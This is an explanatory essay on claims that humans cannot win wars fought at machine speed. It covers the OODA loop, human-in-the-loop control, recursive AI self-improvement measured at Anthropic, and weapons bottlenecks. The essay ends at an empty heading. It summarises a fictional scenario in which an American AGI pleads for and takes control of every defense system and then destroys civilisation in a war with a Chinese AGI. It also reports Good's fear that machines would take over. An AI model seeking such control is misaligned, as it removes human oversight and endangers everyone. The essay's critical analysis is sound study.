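# Self-Improving AI and War at Machine Speed: Could Humans Still Win?

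## What is the claim that humans could not win a war at AI speed?

Some officers and defense analysts argue that an army that keeps people in command will lose to one that hands command to artificial intelligence (AI), because software can read sensor data, pick targets and issue orders much faster than a human staff can. If AI systems also take over the research that produces better AI systems, the gap could widen too quickly for any staff to close it by reorganizing. A government that believed this would have to choose between keeping humans in control of its forces and winning.

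The argument joins two ideas. The first, which the British mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965, is that a machine clever enough to design machines would design a cleverer one. The second, which spread among Chinese and American military writers in 2016 and 2017, is that combat will become too fast for a human brain to follow. James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, combined them in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), where he wrote that any military which insists on human involvement in the fighting "will lose."

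### The loop and the people around it

Much of the vocabulary comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who drew on his experience of the Korean War. Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a cycle of four activities, known as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is and what it could do next, chooses a maneuver and flies it, then observes the result. In charts reproduced on the website Slightly East of New (2017), Boyd applied the same pattern to American and Soviet-built jets over Korea, Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe and the German campaign of 1940. He advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop, so that one's own actions become hard to predict.

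Tempo is how quickly a force can go through successive decisions and actions. NATO defines it relative to the enemy, as Lieutenant-Colonel Alastair Luft of the Canadian Joint Warfare Centre explains in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023). A headquarters that takes an hour over a decision is fast against an opponent who takes a day and slow against one who takes a second. Luft also warns against reading Boyd as simply advocating speed. In Boyd's fuller diagram, orientation never stops, and each decision works like a hypothesis that the next action tests. If a force has misread its situation, cycling faster will only bring it to the wrong action sooner.

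Analysts describe people's role by their position relative to this loop, usually using the definitions in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it selects and attacks them without any human input. The term "autonomous weapon" commonly means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

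The difference between being on the loop and out of the loop can vanish when events move quickly. C-RAM, an American gun system, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The analyst P. W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said its operator has half a second to veto the system and that few operators are willing to challenge its judgment. An operator with formal authority but no time to use it has what is called nominal control. An officer in the loop who approves targets from a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or plans, can also have only nominal control if the proposals arrive too fast to examine. For this reason, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with an operator on the loop if the supervision was limited enough.

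The US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that whether a person counts as "in the loop" now depends on where the analyst draws the loop. He finds the phrase as early as a 1965 report to NASA on artificial intelligence, which recognized only two kinds of control system, those with a human in the loop and those without. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, and on the loop if it means keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force is developing drones that will fly alongside a crewed fighter, with the pilot "calling plays" for them. That may not put the pilot in the loop, since Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has described a person who gives only the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli would drop the loop from policy and ask whether people have meaningful control over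 the system, by whatever means and at whatever stage.

### Good's machine that designs machines

Good worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) makes a short argument that writers on AI have repeated ever since. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to the quotations from his paper at organism.earth.

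The process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion happens if the process speeds up instead of petering out. Good's argument gives a reason to think that a sufficiently clever machine could design a better one, but no reason to think that the next improvement will come as quickly as the last. If each advance is harder to find than the one before, cleverer researchers may only keep the pace steady.

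Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it, which is close to what Good meant by "ultraintelligent". Good expected the gap between the two to be small. He wrote that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, one built at double the cost would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. This was a guess about cost, and Lacey makes the same leap when he places self-improving AGI one step from superintelligence.

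This reasoning does not involve the speed of combat. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, if it proved "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." He later became pessimistic. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, quotes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction," because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He gave rivalry between states as a reason nobody would stop building the machines, but said nothing in the note about how anyone would fight with them.

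### Combat faster than thought

The battlefield singularity is the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought to follow. The phrase comes from Chinese military writers, and *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, introduced it to English-speaking readers. The same year, the retired Marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain called a similar idea hyperwar. They define it as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they attribute it to faster intelligence analysis and command decision support.

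None of this requires a machine that improves itself. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, the gun from which C-RAM derives, on a ship in 1980. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. Engineers wrote its program and still revise it. If that kind of automation spread from missile defense to scouting, targeting, supply and the movement of whole formations, combat could become too fast for commanders to keep up with, even if people were still doing the AI research.

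The reverse is possible too. AI systems could improve one another for years and transform mathematics or medicine while armies went on buying equipment at their usual pace. So a finding that AI now speeds up AI research is weak evidence that a brigade staff will soon be too slow, and a very fast drone battle is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

The two ideas also differ in how fast the change would come. Good imagined a sudden break. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, described militaries gradually ceding decisions to machines, probably over decades, and thought a battlefield singularity unlikely in the near or even the middle term. Such slow change would give governments time to notice and perhaps agree on limits, but self-improving AI would not.

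### The combined argument

Like Lacey, Park (2026) connects self-improving AI with war at machine speed. In *기계의 속도, 인간의 속도* ("Machine Speed, Human Speed"), an April 2026 column in the South Korean newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun*, Park declared that the battlefield had already reached the singularity and that recursive self-improvement had been accelerating AI since late 2025. Park mentions the two developments side by side, while in Lacey's account self-improvement speeds up the war itself. He writes that AGI cuts the interval between new models from months to minutes, the OODA loop shrinks to microseconds, and the systems rewrite themselves between phases of the battle, so that by the end of the first day they may fight ten times better than at the start. People contribute the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and limits, before the fighting begins.

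Stated in full, the argument has five steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research. Systems take over the design of their successors, and progress accelerates.
2. The gains reach weapons and command. Armies put the better systems into drones, sensors and headquarters software soon enough to affect a war.
3. Combat outruns human thought. Decisions come too fast, and in too great a number, for any staff to follow.
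4. Rivalry forces armies to remove people. Each side hands over more decisions for fear that its enemy will do so first.
5. The army that keeps people in command loses.

The argument does not depend equally on every step. The first two explain why the change might be abrupt and why one side might suddenly pull ahead, but the last three could hold with ordinary automation alone. In his essay, Lacey first says that his predictions need AI to reach AGI, but a few paragraphs later he says that it would make little difference to war planners if AGI never came, because the US military's recorded exercises, tests and simulations can train systems good enough for war. If the second statement is right, self-improvement matters more to his timetable than to his conclusion.

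Governments take people out of command because they expect the slower army to lose, so two rivals could both do this even if the expectation is false. A finding that speed does not decide wars would therefore refute the fifth step, defeat, without stopping the fourth, rivalry.

The fifth step does not follow from the third either. If a battle is too fast for people to follow, they cannot direct it from moment to moment. But that does not show that the side with quicker decisions would beat a side with more ammunition, better concealment or a correct reading of the situation.

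### Three meanings of "unwinnable"

People who say humans could not win a war at AI speed mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Lacey claims that a force under human command would lose to a force under machine command. On this reading, the people whose machines fight better still win, so the remedy is to automate before the enemy does. Exercises and recent wars can at least partly test the claim by showing what happens when one side decides faster and other things are roughly equal. The claim is also narrower than it first sounds, because Lacey expects AI to run operations entirely "at least in the most crucial and decisive early engagements." He concedes that the loser may later refuse to accept defeat, drones and missiles may run out, and AGI may prove brittle in situations outside its training data. Soldiers on the ground would then have to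 finish the war.

Scharre instead fears a war that nobody can steer or end, including the apparent winner. People might still choose to start it, but he warns that they may then lose the ability to control escalation or to stop when they choose, and that accidents or unexpected decisions by AI could cause widespread devastation before anyone intervened. He sees automation as the source of the danger, so the same premise about speed leads to the opposite policy. The disagreement comes down to how much an order written in advance can do. Lacey wants officers to test thousands of simulated variations, then put tens of thousands of pages of aims and prohibitions into the commander's intent, which he calls the first and last order the commander gives the system. If the intent rests on a misjudgment of the enemy, as Luft's account of Boyd suggests it often will, a commander on the second day cannot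 correct it in time.

On the last reading, someone may win, but the victory is worth nothing. Nuclear weapons are one reason, because a state that has lost its drones and air defenses in an afternoon can still destroy the victor's cities if some of its missiles survive. In their U.S. Naval Institute article, Allen and Husain write that nuclear weapons let small states like North Korea deter their opponents, and they expect regional powers with their own nuclear umbrella to act more freely against rivals. Lacey cites past false nuclear alerts as a reason to leave the decision to start a war with people, but he does not discuss a nuclear power that retaliates after losing the opening battles.

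The other reason is that the AI may no longer obey. Good made docility a condition of his scheme, and Lacey assumes that superintelligent systems "remain aligned," meaning that they keep pursuing the aims people gave them. A fictional scenario in Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* drops that assumption. An American AGI begs US leaders for control of every defense system, insisting that only an AGI can stop the Chinese one. It takes control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI responds worldwide, and the two destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, sending humanity back to the seventeenth century. The story is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but its leaders give up control for the reason in step 4, fear of the other side's machine, and neither country gains anything by it.

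## How fast does AI improve AI, and how soon would it reach weapons?

Lacey's timetable depends on the first step of the argument, in which AI takes over designing its successors and new models arrive at ever shorter intervals. By autumn 2026 this process had begun but had not gone that far. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because its researchers were using AI. People still set the goals and supervised the work.

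### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, draws on the company's internal records. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The true share was probably higher, because staff counted only lines they could trace to Claude, and the rest included automatically generated files. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

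The eightfold figure is also hard to explain by faster coding alone. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, analyzed the figure along these lines, though colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. Since output rose eightfold, at least one assumption must be wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or engineers may now produce code that they would once have thought not worth the time. Anthropic describes a good deal of such extra code, including more than 800 bug fixes in April 2026 that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

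In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own speed-up.

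Even an accurate measure of how much faster people work would overstate the effect on AI progress, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited stock of chips. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed that labor would have to be about five times faster to double the overall pace. It also reported that a model from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project implies about eight times. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would mean about 40 times. Because these estimates differ so much, a productivity survey is a poor guide to how fast models improve.

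Testing models directly avoids relying on self-reports. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the test is good for comparing models but does not show that real training runs go 52 times faster.

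Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic's staff reviewed research sessions from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a detour. They showed several models the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. But these were moments when people had done badly. At 127 others, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

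In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As Mint explained in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so the estimate relies on the judgment of the systems it describes.

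The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, so doing a quarter of the work also does not mean making a quarter of the progress. Computer scientists call this principle Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into it by June. Once Claude was producing most of the code, people could not review it fast enough.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), who work outside the company, tested judgment more strictly. *TasteVal* set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and budget, and used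 the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

The efficiency multiplier is the computing power an expert needs to reach a result, divided by the computing power the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

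Other results from the same experiment are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much computing power they used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this result does not distinguish the models from people working to the same short deadline. But if sustained acceleration needs new ideas, there was no sign of them in this benchmark.

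Solutions to the problems were also easy to check, whereas real research usually doesn't come with a scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They saw that models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, and that one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check.

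### Is the whole process faster?

METR tried to measure the overall pace in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results from unreleased models. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and said the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

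This was more than some informed people had expected. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The higher estimate may be inflated, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate real progress, and because growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

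A faster trend does not prove that a loop exists, either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index of this kind began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, long before Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code. At roughly the same time, reasoning models arrived and developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A new training method can speed up progress without making the next one easier to find. The case for a loop therefore rests on METR's attribution of the recent acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company by writing that publishing what drives the speed-up could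 help others go faster. He accepted that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to say exactly how much.

### When the loop speeds up

A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for the process to become an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency here means the amount of useful AI work each chip yields, so if efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort spent so far doubles.

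Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency, so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the sequence runs as follows.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
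| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 500 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient. With r at 2, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than about 20 months. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency on a definite date, so it must fail before then. With r at 1, progress keeps a steady pace, and a thousandfold gain in five years would transform the field without any explosion. With r at 0.5, progress slows even though AI does all the research, because each improvement adds more to the difficulty of finding the next one than to the researchers' ability.

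Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization, used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, while at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long. The range is compatible with both an explosion and a process that soon stalls.

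Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a related forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised the model's probability that better research judgment alone could keep progress accelerating from 51 to 88 percent, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment improves as fast in large-scale research as on their eight small problems. The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

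The formula counts only research effort, but AI research also needs experiments, and a thousand times as many ideas are of limited use if the chips can test only a few of them. It keeps r constant, although the easiest improvements probably come first. It also omits the chips that companies keep buying, which can sustain progress even when r is below 1. METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't establish r, because handing work over to AI quickly raises research effort by itself, which would speed up progress for a time even if r were low.

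The formula also shows how much Lacey assumes in Small Wars Journal when he expects new models to arrive minutes apart, slowed only by a shortage of computing power. In the favorable case, with r at 2 and a first doubling of six months, the doubling time falls to about a day after 15 doublings, when AI is some 33,000 times more efficient than at the start. It falls to about eight minutes after 30 doublings, which means getting a billion times as much work out of the same chips. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that assessment, which is in any case a much weaker claim than a billionfold gain.

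### Software that reaches the front in days

An army can benefit from a better model before superintelligence exists, and the benefit can arrive quickly when it comes through software. Cyber operations are the clearest case, because both the weapon and the target are code. A June 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations. A company with engineers at the agency can also supply it with new models.

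Finding software flaws is already faster than fixing them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic reported that defense was now limited by the speed of patching flaws rather than finding them. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to patch every machine that matters. A sudden improvement in AI might therefore help attackers before it helps defenders, even if both had the same model.

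Militaries can also add a new model to their targeting and battle management software, which tracks forces and matches weapons to targets, without building new weapons. Lacey writes that Smart Maven, an American system that combines hundreds of data sources, made targeting five times faster, and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again. He does not explain how these gains were measured. Still, the example shows the quickest way the second step of the argument could happen, in which a military adds a commercial model to a system its officers already use and keeps the missiles it already owns.

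Software has its own delays, because someone has to connect the model to secret data, check that it does not invent targets and teach a staff when to distrust it. A new version can behave differently from the one officers have learned to use, so frequent updates are a burden as well as an advantage. Governments can also block access to a model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. An ally that had built its headquarters software around either one could have lost access over a weekend.

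### Hardware that takes years

New weapons have to go through design, testing and production before they can affect a battle. A hypothetical missile might need 24 months of design, 36 months of testing and 60 months of production, or 120 months in all. If AI made design ten times faster, that stage would take 2.4 months and the whole program 98.4 months, a saving of 18 percent. Even instant design would save only 20 percent, an example of Amdahl's law.

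The full total slightly understates AI's benefit, because factories deliver missiles as they finish them. Production would start after about 38 months instead of 60, so the first missiles would be finished 36 percent sooner. AI could also shorten testing by replacing some flights with simulations. If testing went ten times faster too, the program would take 66 months, a saving of 45 percent, but 60 of those months would be spent in the factory. Engineers would have to trust the simulations, and they normally build that trust by comparing them with real missile firings.

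The timing of AI progress matters as much as its speed. Engineers who began the imaginary missile in December 2026 would finish designing it in December 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn's extrapolation puts superintelligence at about that date, too late to help with design, the stage it could shorten most. The factory would have delivered the whole order more than three years before Erdil's median date of 2040. If an intelligence explosion came soon, armies would therefore have only the weapons they had already built or designed, and the gains would reach the battlefield mainly as new software for those weapons.

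### Do drones remove the bottleneck?

Lacey replies that critics raised the same objection to two early forecasts of AGI, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, whose timelines have so far proved accurate. He adds that mass production does not have to wait for AGI. Ukraine, with an economy he puts at 1/125 the size of America's, makes eight million drones a year and aims to double that within a year. He says American industry, "once geared for war," could make hundreds of millions.

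The point about forecasts has some support, since thezvi estimates that METR's finding puts events several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. But METR measured progress inside a laboratory, and the bottleneck objection concerns what happens after a model leaves it, so an accurate forecast of model progress could still be wrong about how soon armies would benefit.

The drone figures are a better answer because cheap drones avoid much of the delay in the missile example. Their design is simple, factories already make them, and new software can change how they fly. Scaling up Ukraine's output by the size of the American economy would give a billion drones a year, so Lacey's estimate is reasonable as arithmetic. But the phrase "once geared for war" leaves out the time that conversion takes, and the supply of motors, batteries and chips does not grow in step with national income. Lacey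 also does not say how many of Ukraine's drones could find a target without a pilot. An AI model that needs a data center cannot run on a cheap drone, so engineers must either shrink the model to fit a small chip or rely on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on change in people and organizations than on capability. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones, which fits the drop that Jaffe and Sherburn saw when they withheld the scoring method.

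A computer can check whether an interceptor hit a missile, and engineers can practice that problem millions of times. Nobody can check that way whether destroying a bridge will make a government negotiate. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, AI would improve interception and target recognition well before it improved campaign planning, and officers would have good reason to hand over the first two tasks and keep the planning themselves. Lacey's best answer is that organizations change faster under competition than in peace. An army that is losing will retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures in weeks, while a hospital or a bank might take years.

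That answer works better in a long war than in the war Lacey describes. If the opening battles are decisive and last hours or days, nobody will have time to convert a factory or reform a headquarters, and each side will fight with the drones, missiles and trained people it has at the start. A jump in AI would then favor the side that already owned a large stock of weapons able to take new software. The other side's nuclear forces would also affect whether the jump could give a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

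## Why would faster machines push people out of command?

Even an army with millions of drones and the newest software could require an officer to approve every attack. American commanders often talk as if that were the rule. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this requirement is not official US policy, but that senior officers want people in control because they know AI makes mistakes.

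The best-known opponents of such a rule are Allen and Husain, Lacey, and two professors at the US Army War College, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras. None of them speaks for a government. Lacey, Hill and Gerras publish with disclaimers that their views are not those of the Department of Defense, and Allen had retired from the Marine Corps before he wrote about hyperwar. Husain has a commercial interest, since he founded SparkCognition, which has worked on AI for air combat.

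### The case against human approval

Husain and Allen expect commanders to provide "broad, high-level inputs" while machines plan the operation, carry it out and make thousands of individual decisions with no further guidance. Husain was more cautious in a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET. He thought the OODA loop would become so tight that in most places people could hardly stay in it, but he left the decision to start a war to people and expected a human to keep pulling the trigger in low-intensity conflicts. He also thought armies would lose safety and transparency if they removed people too soon, and would suffer against an enemy with a tighter loop if they kept too much human control.

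Military planners use calculators that compare the strength of two forces to predict who would win a battle. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021), Husain proposes dividing the battlefield into a grid and having an AI run that comparison repeatedly for every cell, looking for the smallest movements that would do the most damage. No commander could follow thousands of changing calculations, let alone act on them. Husain argues that a small force under AI control could therefore "always" gather superior strength at the points that mattered, and a larger but slower enemy could not respond. This claim depends on sensors correctly identifying what is in each cell. An enemy that hid its tanks and put out decoys would make the calculations wrong.

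According to the summary of Allen and Husain's 2021 talk, *AI Will Change War*, Allen also advised American leaders to move through the decision loop so quickly that opponents would have to shrink their own loops to nothing and would collapse morally. If the United States adopted the technology late, it would decide more slowly than its opponents and be surprised more often.

In three 2024 essays for War Room, the Army War College's online journal, Hill and Gerras dispute the usual compromise, which is that people working with AI will beat either people or machines alone. In the first, *Meat Versus Machines*, they reject the idea that officers have an intuition no machine can match. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that experts develop reliable intuition when their surroundings are predictable, they can practice repeatedly, and they quickly learn whether they were right. Firefighters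 often have these conditions, but generals almost never do. Hill and Gerras add that an AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them, while an officer who errs in combat may be dead. But an AI also has few real wars to learn from. It can practice against millions of simulated enemies, but nobody will know how closely they resemble the real one until the fighting starts.

In the second essay, Hill and Gerras say that even if people do judge better than AI, the pace of a major war would cancel the advantage. They compare a future headquarters to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. When they fall behind, they eat the chocolates or stuff them in their hats, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped ones, orders the belt to go faster. Officers with a growing backlog of decisions would also find their own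 ways to clear it. They might approve recommendations in batches without looking at each one, accept whatever the AI proposed, or change the system's settings without permission, for instance by lowering the threshold at which the AI can act alone. Each shortcut would look like success from outside, but the officers would be in control in name only.

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls this outcome the worst of both options, because human review slows the army without adding safety. Hill and Gerras's evidence for it comes mainly from reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, so their three-step decline is a prediction about a larger and faster war.

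In the last essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) explain why they expect Russia and China to hand lethal decisions to machines anyway. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and will struggle to find recruits. Their leaders also fear an American lead, and they worry about coups, which are less likely when software replaces soldiers. Hill and Gerras conclude that the United States should develop such systems, test them until they beat the best human experts, and negotiate limits at the same time.

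In the first seconds of the resulting battle, as Lacey describes it, software agents defend friendly networks, attack the enemy's and fight a similar battle in space. Thousands of swarms follow, each with thousands of drones. Some drones exist only to be shot down while reporting what hit them, so that the next wave can strike it. Command agents travel with the swarms in case communications fail, and more senior agents can overrule them. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 attacking the first, an agent reassigns some of the other 9,000.

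In Small Wars Journal, Lacey responds to a proposal from the company Scale AI to keep people on the loop, where they could intervene even if that meant losing some speed. He argues that a force which did so would be "shattered the moment a human slows the AI's tempo." Hill and Gerras fear that people would pretend to keep up, while Lacey fears that they would insist the machines wait for them. In either case, the remedy is for people to say what they want before the battle and then stay out of it.

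### Too many decisions, or too little time

A headquarters can be too slow in two ways, and only one is a reason to remove people. All these writers treat human slowness as a single problem.

The volume limit is a shortage of reviewers. Suppose a proper review takes 90 seconds, so one person working without pause can do 40 an hour. If a system proposes 1,000 attacks an hour, 25 people can keep up. At 100,000 attacks an hour, the headquarters needs 2,500 people, or about 7,500 in three shifts. A large army could find that many trained officers if it thought the reviews were worth having.

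Even a small shortfall in review capacity creates a growing backlog. If 1,100 decisions arrive each hour and the reviewers can handle 1,000, then after ten hours a thousand decisions are waiting and a new one will wait an hour for attention. Many of the targets will have moved by then. Hill and Gerras expect officers to approve in batches at this point. With batches of 100, the original 25 people can process 100,000 proposals an hour, but they have only nine-tenths of a second for each target.

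Extra reviewers also help only if each can judge a decision separately. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre describes an imagined soccer match with 100 players a side and 50 balls. Human teams could not play it without a completely different organization, whereas a swarm might coordinate every player at once. In Lacey's example, sending drones to one target takes them away from another, so a reviewer approving the move would need to know what the other reviewers had just approved. More staff can therefore keep up with a list of fixed targets much more easily than with a swarm that keeps changing its plan.

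The delay limit is a shortage of time. If an engagement lasts five seconds and a review takes 90, adding reviewers won't help. Better sensors sometimes can, by detecting the threat earlier. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second covers 1,250 meters in five seconds, so a ship that first detects it at that distance has to respond automatically. An aircraft whose radar finds the same missile 30 kilometers away gives the defenders two minutes, which is enough time for a person to review it.

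In March 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the Pentagon would delegate authority to a machine only for things that "go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare," according to the Daily Herald. Missile defense and jamming still fit that description, and cyber defense is moving toward it. According to an industry tracker cited by The Cipher Brief, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it fell to a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. A defender who has a day to respond has time for a 90-second review, so the danger now comes from the slow paperwork around it. If the average fell to one minute, the review itself would take too long.

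Most decisions in a war leave more time than that. Lacey writes that the OODA loop will collapse to microseconds, which may be true of the computing, but a drone still needs time to reach its target. If the flight takes ten minutes, a review before launch lengthens the attack by 15 percent, and a review during the flight adds no time. An officer choosing which bridges to destroy, how many missiles to hold back or whether to open a second front has hours or days. For these decisions, the case against human approval depends on how many there are, and more money and training would let people review more of them.

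In Lacey's account, machines would make some decisions that people have time to make. If losses in the Taiwan Strait became too heavy, he writes, agents could bring in forces from other regions or even abandon operations there "in search of better opportunities elsewhere." A president should decide whether to abandon Taiwan, and could do so in an hour. Lacey might reply that the fleet would be lost in that hour, but software could move ships out of danger in seconds and leave people to decide whether the United States was giving up.

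### The automation dilemma

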